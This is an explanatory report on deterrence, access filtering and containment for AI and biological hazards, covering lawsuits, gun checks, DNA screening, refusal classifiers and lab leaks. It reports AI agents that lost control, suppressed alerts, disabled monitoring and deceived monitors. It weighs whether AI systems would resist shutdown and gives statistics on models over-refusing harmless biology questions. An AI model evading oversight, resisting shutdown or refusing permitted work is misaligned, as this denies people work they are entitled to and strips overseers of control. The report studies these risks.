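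*California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes the state's two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that the testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. To support this second claim, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. It is asking the court to act on harm that could have happened as well as harm that did, much as a penalty for near misses would.

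OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out his company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). IBTimes UK reported in the week of the filing that no court had yet ruled on either claim.

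The fines would probably matter less than the other remedies. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court treated 80 of these incidents as one violation each, a defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court order requiring the company to change its practices. That order would act more like a court-written regulation for one company than a punishment.

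The state also relies heavily on the company for its evidence. The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports, and IBTimes UK notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta complains that the true extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been open enough. Yet if courts punish companies for the incidents they report, other developers may look less hard for incidents or write less down. Punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself would reduce that temptation, but only if someone could discover the concealment.

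Other cases concern harm to users and the public. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The claims listed in ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* include negligence and strict liability. A company is liable for negligence only if it was careless, whereas under strict liability it pays even if it took reasonable care. Strict liability means a court doesn't have to decide how carefully a developer should have tested a new kind of model, which the developer usually knows more about than the judge. It doesn't help when the harm is too large for the developer to pay for. Suing Altman personally puts his own money at risk as well, but his wealth is also limited.

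OpenAI has compared AI safeguards to the road improvements, seat belts and traffic laws that made cars safer. Traffic penalties suit driving because police can stop the same driver many times and most drivers carry insurance that covers a typical crash. Liability could also work for the ordinary failures of AI products, such as bad medical advice, which are frequent enough for courts to learn from and small enough for a large developer to pay for.

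### Punishing people who misuse AI

Someone who uses an AI model to commit fraud is still guilty of fraud, so existing penalties apply to most misuse. But AI can make those penalties a weaker deterrent. A model that writes convincing messages in 20 languages increases what a fraudster can gain, and one that helps him hide evidence lowers his chance of being caught.

The chance of being caught depends a good deal on where the model runs. A company that runs the model for its customers can keep records of their requests and give evidence to the police. If each fraudulent request independently had a one per cent chance of being detected, a user who sent 100 of them would have a 63 per cent chance of being detected at least once. When someone runs an open-weight model at home, the developer has no such records, although the police may still trace the money or the victims' messages. More monitoring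 of hosted models would make punishment more certain but would somewhat reduce other users' privacy.

Records help only if somebody acts on them. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at a school, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The lawsuit uses the threat of liability to make it more likely that someone notices a dangerous user. This could be useful because the company has assets to lose, while an attacker about to shoot people may not care about prison. But a company afraid of lawsuits might report thousands of harmless users to be safe.

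### Whether an AI system can be deterred

Becker's model assumes that the offender foresees the punishment and prefers to avoid it. It is unclear how far either assumption holds for an AI system. A fine would not deter a system that owns nothing, and shutting down one copy takes little away from the system if other copies keep running. A system might act to avoid being shut down, but it would then also have a reason to hide what it was doing.

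Offenders also have less reason to fear punishment if they can evade detection. According to the Associated Press, the California complaint cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Models that can tell a test from real use may also behave well only when they expect someone to be watching.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems legal rights so that they have something to lose by fighting humans. Humans might shut an AI system down, and the system might attack them first. Each side may attack because it fears the other, even though both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make enforceable contracts, own property and sue for damages. Both sides could then gain from trade, and would lose that gain by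 fighting.

Suppose an attack would bring an AI system a single gain of 10, while peace without trade would bring it 1 a year for five years. The system does better by attacking, since 10 is more than 5. If trade raises the value of peace to 4 a year, peace brings 20 and the system does better by not attacking. If the system owned property, a court could also punish it by taking that property.

The remedy depends on the system wanting what trade can provide, and on humans still having something worth buying. If the system's expected gain from an attack rose to 30, the same trade would no longer be enough to deter it. More capable systems might well expect larger gains, so this kind of deterrence could weaken as the possible harm grew. The remedy would also give AI systems money and legal power, which a system with harmful aims could use.

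In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to design AI agents to obey the law and refuse illegal orders, without relying on the agents' fear of punishment. The law could place duties on an agent without giving it rights. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about "AI henchmen", agents that serve a principal loyally and break the law whenever that helps. A human employee may refuse an illegal order because he could go to prison, and replacing him with an agent that has no such fear would remove a check on his employer.

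Unlike an agent that only fears punishment, an agent designed this way would behave lawfully even when nobody could catch it. But a developer has to make the design work. California alleges that OpenAI's models fail to follow instructions and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. If developers can't reliably make agents follow their own instructions, they will struggle to make them follow the law, which is longer, vaguer and different in every country. For now, threatening to punish the people who build and run AI systems probably prevents more harm than threatening the systems themselves.

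### Deterrence between states

No court can hold a powerful state accountable for a catastrophe, so states deter one another with threats. The best-known case is mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power could destroy the other even after suffering an attack, so neither gains by attacking first. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a counterpart for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It concerns attempts to develop superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

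Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing towards superintelligence threatens its rivals in either case, because it could lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

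Their list of possible responses starts with espionage and moves up to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training, then open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think a state could hardly protect itself. Building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and the staff could still include a saboteur.

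MAIM differs from ordinary punishment because the sabotage comes before the harm and is supposed to prevent it. It is more like slashing the tyres of a bank robber's car than sending him to prison. The threatened loss is also much smaller than in a nuclear war. If, for illustration, a government valued sole control of superintelligence at $100 trillion and expected to lose $1 trillion on a failed attempt, it would still gain on average by trying unless rivals could stop the project about 99 times in 100. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that officials might accept a chance of more than ten per cent of losing control of an AI system if the alternative was falling behind a rival. Leaders willing to take that risk might also risk sabotage.

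For MAIM to work, rivals have to know when a project has become dangerous. A missile launch is visible from space, but a training run that is about to produce superintelligence may look like any other. A state could therefore sabotage a harmless project or act too late to stop a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that spying on AI companies is fairly easy, and that an undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most of them. They also expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems could in future carry out inspections and report only whether a project obeyed the rules, to protect its secrets.

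The inspections are the less certain part of that answer. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to AI development partly because nobody can verify one, but MAIM would also be much more stable if such verification were possible. Espionage may partly substitute for it, but companies can improve their security, and a spy who finds a project may still be unable to judge how close it is to success.

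Hendrycks and colleagues point out that sabotage is easy to disguise because training runs often go wrong by themselves. But a government that blames a software bug will try again. Secret sabotage can therefore delay a project without deterring anyone, unless the government already knows what its rivals are prepared to do. For that reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, even if particular operations stay secret.

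The other main objection is that sabotage could start a war. A country whose data centre has been blown up may not accept that the attack was limited, especially if the building also served hospitals and banks. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree in advance which actions will lead to which responses, use cyberattacks rather than missiles where possible, and build large data centres far from cities. They also want states to separate dangerous projects from everyday AI services and not attack those services. These measures would reduce the danger, though each needs cooperation between governments that are threatening each other. The superpowers managed similar cooperation in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable.

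Hendrycks and colleagues describe the standoff as a temporary way to gain time for better verification. They consider terrorists too unpredictable to deter, so they would instead restrict access to advanced chips, model weights and dangerous AI capabilities.

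## Filtering who gets access, and to what

A filter can stop an attacker who doesn't fear punishment by keeping him from getting what he needs. But it has to distinguish him from everyone who wants the same thing for ordinary reasons. For example, a filter meant to keep fertiliser from bomb-makers has to deal with buyers who mostly want it for growing plants.

Some filters examine people, as when an army checks the record of a soldier who will guard warheads. These checks happen once or every few years, so they can be thorough, but they miss someone who changes after passing. Other filters examine requests, as when an AI company's software declines a question about growing a dangerous virus. These check every request, but the software usually has only the words to judge by. Filters on purchases usually examine both the buyer and the goods, and the seller can hold the goods while somebody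 investigates.

### Why rare attackers are hard to find

A filter's sensitivity is the share of real attackers it catches. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless people it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of attackers in the whole group. When attackers are very rare, the base rate matters more than either of the other two.

Suppose an online service has ten million users, of whom ten are attackers. Its screen catches 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag nearly all ten attackers, along with about 100,000 harmless people. The chance that a flagged person is an attacker is

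P = s × b / (s × b + w × (1 − b))

where s is the sensitivity, w is the false positive rate and b is the base rate. Here P is about one in 10,000. The next table repeats the calculation for a group of 10,000 professionals that includes one attacker, and assumes that investigating each flagged person takes 20 hours.

| | Ten million users | 10,000 professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers in the group | 10 | 1 |
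| Attackers flagged, on average | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| Harmless people flagged | About 100,000 | About 100 |
| Chance that a flagged person is an attacker | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| Time needed to investigate everyone flagged | About 2 million hours | About 2,000 hours |

One investigator could investigate all the flagged professionals in a year, while the flagged users would take a staff of about 1,000 the same time. The better odds in the fourth row come from assuming that a professional is 100 times more likely than a user to be an attacker. If professionals were no more dangerous than users, a flagged professional would be no more likely to be guilty than a flagged user, but there would still be only 100 professionals to interview.

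Raising the sensitivity from 99 to 100 per cent would hardly change these figures. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half of the flagged users to be attackers.

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what happens to the people flagged. A visit from the police gives a user much stronger grounds for complaint than a refusal, which the user can get around by rephrasing the question or looking in a textbook. Closing a service to everyone except 10,000 professionals also turns away 9,990,000 people without investigating any of them, a drawback the table leaves out.

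### Background checks and permits for guns

Anyone in the United States who buys a gun from a licensed dealer fills in an application, which the dealer submits to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) or, in some states, to a state agency. Officials then search for anything that legally bars the buyer, such as a serious criminal conviction. This is much easier than predicting who will shoot someone, but a buyer with a clean record passes regardless of what he intends to do with the gun.

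A background check on a gun buyer usually takes minutes, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*. If the dealer has no answer after three business days, the dealer may go ahead with the sale. Federal law doesn't require a check for sales between private individuals, but 21 states and the District of Columbia require one for most private handgun sales.

Unresolved cases therefore end in approval by default. *Fast Facts* (2021), from the gun industry's trade association, NSSF, reports that from 2013 to 2015 officials resolved about 79 per cent of delayed checks within the three days. Of the checks that took longer, 12 per cent ended in a refusal, by which time the buyer might already have had the gun. Making everyone wait for a decision would have stopped those sales but also delayed the other 88 per cent.

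The FBI's background check system stopped more than 110,000 attempts to buy guns from dealers in 2024, according to Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws. Giffords says other barred buyers get through because states submit their records voluntarily and some submit few. The number of refusals doesn't measure how many shootings the checks prevented, since some of those buyers would have harmed nobody and others may have found a gun elsewhere. A refusal can still help the police, since the Department of Justice says a 2022 law requires the FBI to tell local officers about it within 24 hours.

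Researchers compare homicide rates in states with different laws to find out whether the checks save lives. The research organisation RAND has reviewed these studies for a decade. Its *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) found moderate evidence, RAND's second-highest grade, that checks on private sales reduce homicides. The fifth edition of RAND's review drew on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first, and RAND (2026) reported more confidence that laws requiring a permit to buy a gun may also reduce homicides. According to We Are The Mighty, a military news site, the evidence is still only "limited" for permits but moderate for checks by dealers.

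Siegel (2024), in *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, reached nearly the opposite ranking. He followed 48 states from 1976 to 2022 and compared the change in homicide rates after a state passed a new law with the change in states without one. Universal background checks at the point of sale had no clear association with gun homicides. Permit laws were associated with an 18.3 per cent lower gun homicide rate, though the plausible range was 1.9 to 32 per cent. Permit laws had no clear association with homicides by other means, as one would expect if the permits were responsible for the lower rate.

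The two rankings conflict less than they seem to, because RAND grades the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the effect. Siegel points out that until recently researchers made little distinction between background checks at the point of sale and checks for a permit, so some of the apparent success of universal checks may be due to permits.

Siegel suggests two reasons why permits might work better. Applicants generally have to appear in person at a law enforcement agency, and officials search state records, which are better at revealing lesser offences such as domestic violence. But only seven of the states he studied had such laws, and gun homicide may already have been falling in them. Estimates for a single law also vary. One study covered by *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* put the reduction from Connecticut's 1995 permit law at 40 per cent, but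 a second method gave a smaller figure.

### Vetting people who handle pathogens and warheads

American laboratory workers must pass a security risk assessment, similar to a gun background check, before they handle select agents. The FBI looks for specific legal bars, and an approval lasts at most three years. Thousands of people have approval, few enough that the government can check all of them and still look closely at doubtful cases.

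Attacks with pathogens are too rare for a study like Siegel's, but the rules' effect on research is somewhat easier to measure. Dias and colleagues (2010) found that after the American laws of 2001 and 2002, research on anthrax and Ebola cost two to five times as much per paper. Some of that increase may reflect a large increase in funding for the field, which also paid for buildings and equipment.

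The American armed forces go further with nuclear weapons. Under the Personnel Reliability Program, which dates from the 1960s, commanders judge whether each person who works with the weapons is trustworthy and stable. They consider medical records, disciplinary records and a background investigation, and they keep monitoring those who pass. Heavy drinking, debt or a bad divorce can be enough to suspend a person's duties.

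In the mid-1970s the armed forces removed roughly 5,000 of about 120,000 people from the programme each year, according to Herbert Abrams's *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991). Almost none of them can have been planning to steal or set off a warhead. As a test for saboteurs, the programme therefore had a false positive rate of about 4 per cent a year, which would be intolerable for a service with ten million users. The armed forces could accept it because most of those people moved to other work and one missed saboteur could do so much damage.

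The programme also depends on people reporting themselves and each other. In 2014 the US Air Force found that dozens of missile officers at a base in Montana, who had passed a reliability check, had cheated on proficiency tests or failed to report friends they knew had cheated.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who researched anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. If so, a filter on purchases would not have stopped him, because he already had the spores through his work and the skill to prepare them.

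The security risk assessment did not exist in 2001, but Ivins still had access to dangerous pathogens in 2007, years after it was introduced. He had no disqualifying conviction. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts, reporting in 2011, concluded that his psychiatric history should have kept him out of such work, and that his employers could have found it in his records if they had looked. That judgment is easier to make in hindsight. Many people with similar histories never hurt anyone, and a rule that excluded them all might also discourage scientists from seeking treatment.

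The case against Ivins remains open to doubt. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The FBI had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who turned out to be innocent and received a $5.8 million settlement. Investigators used genetic evidence to link the spores to a flask in Ivins's care, but in 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, also found weaknesses in the genetic testing and statistics. The FBI relied on other evidence too, including Ivins's unusual night-time hours in the laboratory.

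Even if the FBI chose the wrong man, an insider is still a plausible culprit, because the letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax, which relatively few laboratories held. In 2012 the government added a requirement that laboratories judge whether workers are suitable before giving them access to the most dangerous select agents, including anthrax, and keep assessing them afterwards. Commanders do much the same with people who work with nuclear weapons. This makes it more likely that somebody will notice a change in a worker, but an approved worker can still misuse whatever he can reach alone.

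### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists often order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a molecule that can work in a living cell. The company can confirm that the customer works for a real laboratory with a reason to want the DNA, and it can compare the sequence with a database of dangerous ones. A match doesn't prove bad intent, since people developing vaccines need parts of dangerous viruses, so staff may have to ask the customer about the project.

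Sequence screening has traditionally looked for similarity to known hazards. In a test published in 2025, Wittmann and colleagues found that AI protein-design tools could produce variants of dangerous proteins that existing screening software did not reliably detect. They told the people responsible for the software before publishing, and updated versions did much better. Chan and colleagues also describe an evaluation of four screening systems in which some updated tools could detect such proteins. Wittmann and colleagues warned, however, that better design tools would soon require better screening. In ABC-Bench, a set of computer-based biology tests, every AI agent outperformed the median human expert on tasks that included evading screening. None of the tests required making a working pathogen.

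A sequence filter therefore needs regular updates, unlike a minimum age for buying alcohol. Chan and colleagues want screening software to consider what a sequence does as well as what it resembles, and they want companies to also check customers and keep secure records of orders. Some laboratories now have benchtop machines that make DNA on the spot, and Chan and colleagues recommend building tamper-resistant screening into them.

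Customers may worry that a company screening their DNA orders will learn their trade secrets, and governments may not want to hand out a list of dangerous sequences. SecureDNA, a screening system, compares an order with the list without revealing the order to the screener or the list to the customer.

The rules for screening are less settled than the technology. Under an American framework from 2024, researchers with federal funding were to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, and in early 2026 two American senators, Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, introduced a bill with the same aim. Without a binding rule, companies that screen have costs that their competitors can avoid.

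### Refusals and classifiers in AI models

AI developers filter requests in two main ways. They use refusal training to teach the model to decline dangerous requests. They may also add a classifier, a separate program that reads the request, the answer or both, and stops the exchange if it detects forbidden content. Developers can update a classifier without retraining the model.

Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested classifiers on a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, using 10,000 prompts designed to extract dangerous answers. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. In a sample of ordinary traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance, and the computing needed rose by about 24 per cent. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a newer version of the classifiers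 refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic and added about 1 per cent to the computing needed.

With ten million harmless requests a day, refusing an extra 0.38 per cent would mean 38,000 wrongful refusals, and refusing 0.05 per cent would mean 5,000. That may be acceptable if each user loses only one answer. If the company also closed the accounts or reported the users to the police, it would have the same problem with large numbers of false alarms as the service in the table.

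The average also doesn't show which users are most affected. A person asking for recipes will seldom trigger a biology classifier, but a virologist may trigger it every day. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured this conflict with 542 prompts written by specialists. A model should refuse 398 of them for ordinary users and answer the other 144. The researchers gave each prompt to 52 models ten times, without trying to trick them.

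Individual models refused between 5.6 and 96.4 per cent of the dangerous prompts. The strictest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered only 76.3 per cent of the prompts it should have answered, whereas most models answered more than 98 per cent. Marshall and colleagues deliberately included many harmless prompts close to the boundary, and the wrongful refusals clustered there, so the result doesn't mean that Claude refuses a quarter of all biology questions. They also counted a dangerous answer as a failure whether or not it was accurate enough to help anyone, so the scores don't measure how much harm a model could do.

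Part of the conflict seems avoidable. Between two runs a few weeks apart, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5 to 73.5 per cent of the dangerous prompts, and it still answered almost as many harmless ones. Over a similar period, the refusal rate for dangerous prompts fell by 15 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and by 12 for xAI's Grok 4.20. A safety test of a hosted model can therefore go out of date within weeks, even though the model's name stays the same.

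The four strictest models were also weak on the same topic, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons. It accounted for more than 40 per cent of the dangerous prompts that each of them answered. Strict filtering by one company protects the public less if other companies' models answer the same questions, and only ten of the 398 dangerous prompts were consistently refused by every model. Marshall and colleagues therefore want developers to adopt a common minimum standard.

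Refusal training suits chatbots better than it suits the specialised models that biologists use to design proteins or genes. Chan and colleagues explain that these models work with sequences and can't represent the user's intent, so they can't refuse a request on that basis. Controlling who may use them matters more, but developers seldom match access to danger. In a survey of these tools, about 62 per cent of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open-source, and a tool's usefulness for misuse did not correlate with how easy it was to get.

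### Checking who is asking

A question about how antibodies recognise a virus could come from someone designing a vaccine or someone hoping to defeat one. If both use the same words, no classifier can tell them apart. Anyone can claim to work at a hospital, so *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that developers rely on evidence that is harder to fake, such as confirmation from the user's employer.

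In Wybitul's scheme, the model starts to write an answer and a classifier sorts the answer into a risk category, such as advanced virology. The system then checks whether the user has the credentials for that category, and stops the answer if not. It answers everyday questions without credentials and refuses clearly harmful requests from anyone. Wybitul suggests starting with two categories, standard and high-risk, and having outside companies verify users so that developers don't have to build their own system.

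Wybitul also suggests building the classifier into the model. During training, the developer would send examples of advanced virology to a small section of the network with a gate in front of it. The model would learn to open the gate whenever an answer required that knowledge, and opening it would trigger the credential check. This would avoid a weakness of small external classifiers, which may fail to interpret answers written by a much more capable model. But the proposal is theoretical, and he acknowledges that nobody has shown it to work in a large language model.

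Marshall and colleagues divide biological knowledge similarly. Everyone could ask about ordinary biology, and verified researchers could also ask about methods that have both medical and harmful uses. A narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe would be closed to everyone except specially vetted people who test the safeguards.

Some developers already check identities. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security professionals fuller use of its models once they have verified their identity. An identity check adds some deterrence by making users easier to trace, but it provides little evidence of what they intend. Confirmation from an employer provides more, though it favours people at well-known institutions over independent researchers and those in poorer countries. Both methods leave the developer or its contractor with a record that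 links a person's name to sensitive questions.

### Restricting a whole model or one ability

Anthropic used the simplest kind of access control for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected organisations, including large technology companies, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers found them. This restriction doesn't need a classifier that can recognise an attack, but it also withholds the model from people who want it for translation or tax advice.

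OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills Critical, the highest level in its safety policy, and then released the model with different abilities for different users. The rollout began in September 2026 with a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers gets the full cyber abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI plans to widen that group through its Daybreak programme.

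Releasing a public version lets far more people benefit from the model, but it depends on that version's refusals working across millions of accounts. Vetting should work best for a small group, as with nuclear weapons, because a company can investigate 100 doubtful applicants. But keeping the group small leaves many defenders without the tool.

Neither arrangement solves the insider problem seen at Fort Detrick. An approved organisation may have thousands of staff, and the developer has probably met only a few of them. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a distinct risk because they can bypass verification and monitoring. Developers can limit the damage by approving named people instead of whole companies, giving each person access only to the capabilities their job requires, and reviewing records of what verified users do. An approval that lasts for years without review would have the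 same weakness as the security risk assessment.

### Access tiers set by a regulator

Under these arrangements, the company that sells access also decides who gets it, and can earn revenue from each approval. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes giving the decision to regulators or an independent standards body. The lowest tier would contain deliberately limited models for education, which anyone could use anonymously or download. The middle tier, for research and business, would require registration, identity checks and monitoring that become stricter as capability rises. The top tier would contain the most capable models, which only vetted organisations could use, for approved purposes. The operator would keep full records and could withdraw access.

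An evaluator would assign a model to a tier based on its capability, how independently it can act, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. The highest tier indicated by any of these would apply, so a company could not get a powerful model into the lowest tier by describing it as a homework helper. Within a tier, models with better evidence of safety could have wider access.

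The highest-score rule is cautious, but if an evaluator wrongly rates a harmless model as dangerous on one measure, good results on the other three can't correct the mistake. The top tier would also cover much ordinary work, since millions of people use the most capable models for writing and programming, and few of those tasks need vetting. Wybitul's scheme would require credentials only when an answer entered a risky field, which seems a better fit for general-purpose models. It does need a reliable classifier, whereas Toh and Jain's top tier would still offer some protection if the classifier failed.

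Neither scheme can control copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Both are also designed for dangers that come from users, but the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's own agents, so there was no customer to screen.

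## Containing a hazard within a boundary

Containment is meant for hazards that can escape without anyone trying to obtain them, such as a virus on a technician's sleeve or an AI agent that finds a way onto the internet. Biologists have graded laboratory containment by level since the 1970s and recorded many of the failures, so laboratories offer some of the best evidence on how well containment works.

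### The four biosafety levels

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, the manual that defines biosafety levels 1 to 4 (BSL-1 to BSL-4). According to its 2009 edition, the manual first appeared in 1984 and is advisory, though some laws have made it binding. Each level keeps the precautions of the levels below and adds its own. The table lists the main additions.

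| Level | Typical agent | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Basic training, hand-washing, no eating or drinking | Coats and gloves, open benches | A sink and surfaces that are easy to clean |
| BSL-2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted entry, warning signs, training on the particular germ | Safety cabinet for work that may splash or spray | Self-closing doors, a steriliser for waste |
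| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Medical checks on staff, no open work with the germ outside a cabinet | Respirators where needed | Two sets of doors, sealed surfaces, air that flows inward |
| BSL-4 | Ebola virus | Change of clothes on the way in, shower on the way out | Sealed glovebox, or a full-body suit with its own air supply | Separate building or isolated zone, with filtered exhaust and treated waste water |

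A safety cabinet is a ventilated box that draws air away from the worker and filters it. At BSL-3, the whole room also draws air inward, so when a door opens, air flows in rather than out.

A laboratory chooses its biosafety level by assessing both the agent and the work. Biologists sort agents into four risk groups by how serious the disease is, how easily it spreads and whether a treatment or vaccine exists. The University of Illinois warns that these groups "correlate with but do not equate to biosafety levels". The laboratory must also consider how much of the agent it will handle, at what concentration, and whether the procedure could put droplets or dust into the air. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, describes a biosafety level as the conclusion of a risk assessment.

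A hospital laboratory can test a patient's sample for anthrax at BSL-2. Growing the same bacteria in large quantities calls for BSL-3, because a spill could put far more spores into the air.

Because the levels have no failure probabilities attached, nobody can say how many times safer BSL-4 is than BSL-3.

### From Asilomar to the manual

Concern about genetic engineering did much to shape the scheme. In 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that a common gut bacterium carrying, say, a gene from a tumour virus might spread among people. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree how the work could restart.

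They recommended matching containment to the estimated risk, in four grades from minimal to high, and ruled out some experiments for the time being. They also wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This "biological containment" is a physical constraint in the sense used here, because it would limit the damage even if the boundary failed.

In June 1976, NIH turned these ideas into guidelines for the research it funded. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment. For some experiments, researchers could use either a more secure laboratory or a weaker strain of bacteria. The feared epidemics did not happen, and NIH began to relax the rules in 1978. CDC had already classified ordinary germs by hazard in 1974, and the 1984 manual gave laboratories a common set of four levels for handling them.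 Anthropic later modeled its AI safety tiers on the biosafety levels.

Asilomar is a good precedent for starting with strict rules and loosening them as evidence comes in. It is weaker evidence that the strict rules prevented any harm, because the experiments may have been fairly safe all along.

### How pathogens have got out

Sometimes the boundary fails. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later gave a second-hand account in which workers removed a clogged exhaust filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit that the military was responsible until 1992. Two years later the American biologist Matthew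 Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. They estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused all the deaths.

A government-funded institute and a vaccine company, Merial, shared a site at Pirbright in southern England, where they worked with the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in cattle. In August 2007 the disease appeared on a nearby farm. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old, damaged waste pipes into the soil during heavy rain, and that construction lorries had carried the contaminated mud past the farm. People had known for several years that the pipes needed work, but the parties had not agreed who should pay. The outbreak reached eight farms and cost the government and farmers roughly £150 million.

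In other cases the walls and filters work, but somebody carries the pathogen through them by mistake. After the SARS epidemic ended in July 2003, having killed nearly 800 people, the virus infected laboratory staff in three places. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* counts one infection in Singapore, one in Taiwan and four at a single laboratory in China. It dates all six to 2003, but the Chinese outbreak came in 2004. The Singapore patient was a student who worked on West Nile virus and did not know that SARS had contaminated his samples. In Beijing, staff took virus they thought they had killed into an ordinary laboratory. Nine people fell ill in the resulting outbreak, and the mother of one researcher died. The Taiwanese researcher worked at BSL-4, the strictest level, and probably caught the virus while cleaning up a spill.

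CDC, which helps write the manual, made similar mistakes in 2014. In June, one of its high-containment laboratories sent anthrax to less protected ones after using a procedure that did not reliably kill it, potentially exposing about 80 staff. None fell ill. The agency then learned that another of its laboratories had contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with the deadly H5N1 strain and sent it to poultry researchers, who discovered the contamination after their chickens died. A scientist had rushed the work, taking 51 minutes for a procedure that should have taken at least 90. In July, workers at an NIH site in Maryland found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room, and some of the virus was still alive.

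The laboratories involved in the Beijing outbreak and the CDC anthrax exposures needed a reliable test to confirm that the pathogen in a sample was dead before anyone moved it. A stronger wall would not have prevented either incident.

### How often laboratories fail

One study that *Biorisk Management* cites found 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. Staff errors in following procedures accounted for 69.3 per cent of the 309. The best figures on infections at work come from countries that require reports. American laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of possible releases from 2004 to 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved infections, and none of the infected workers died or infected anyone else. About 10,600 Americans had approval to handle the most tightly controlled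 pathogens and toxins in 2010. If the number was similar in the other years, about one worker in 6,800 caught an infection each year.

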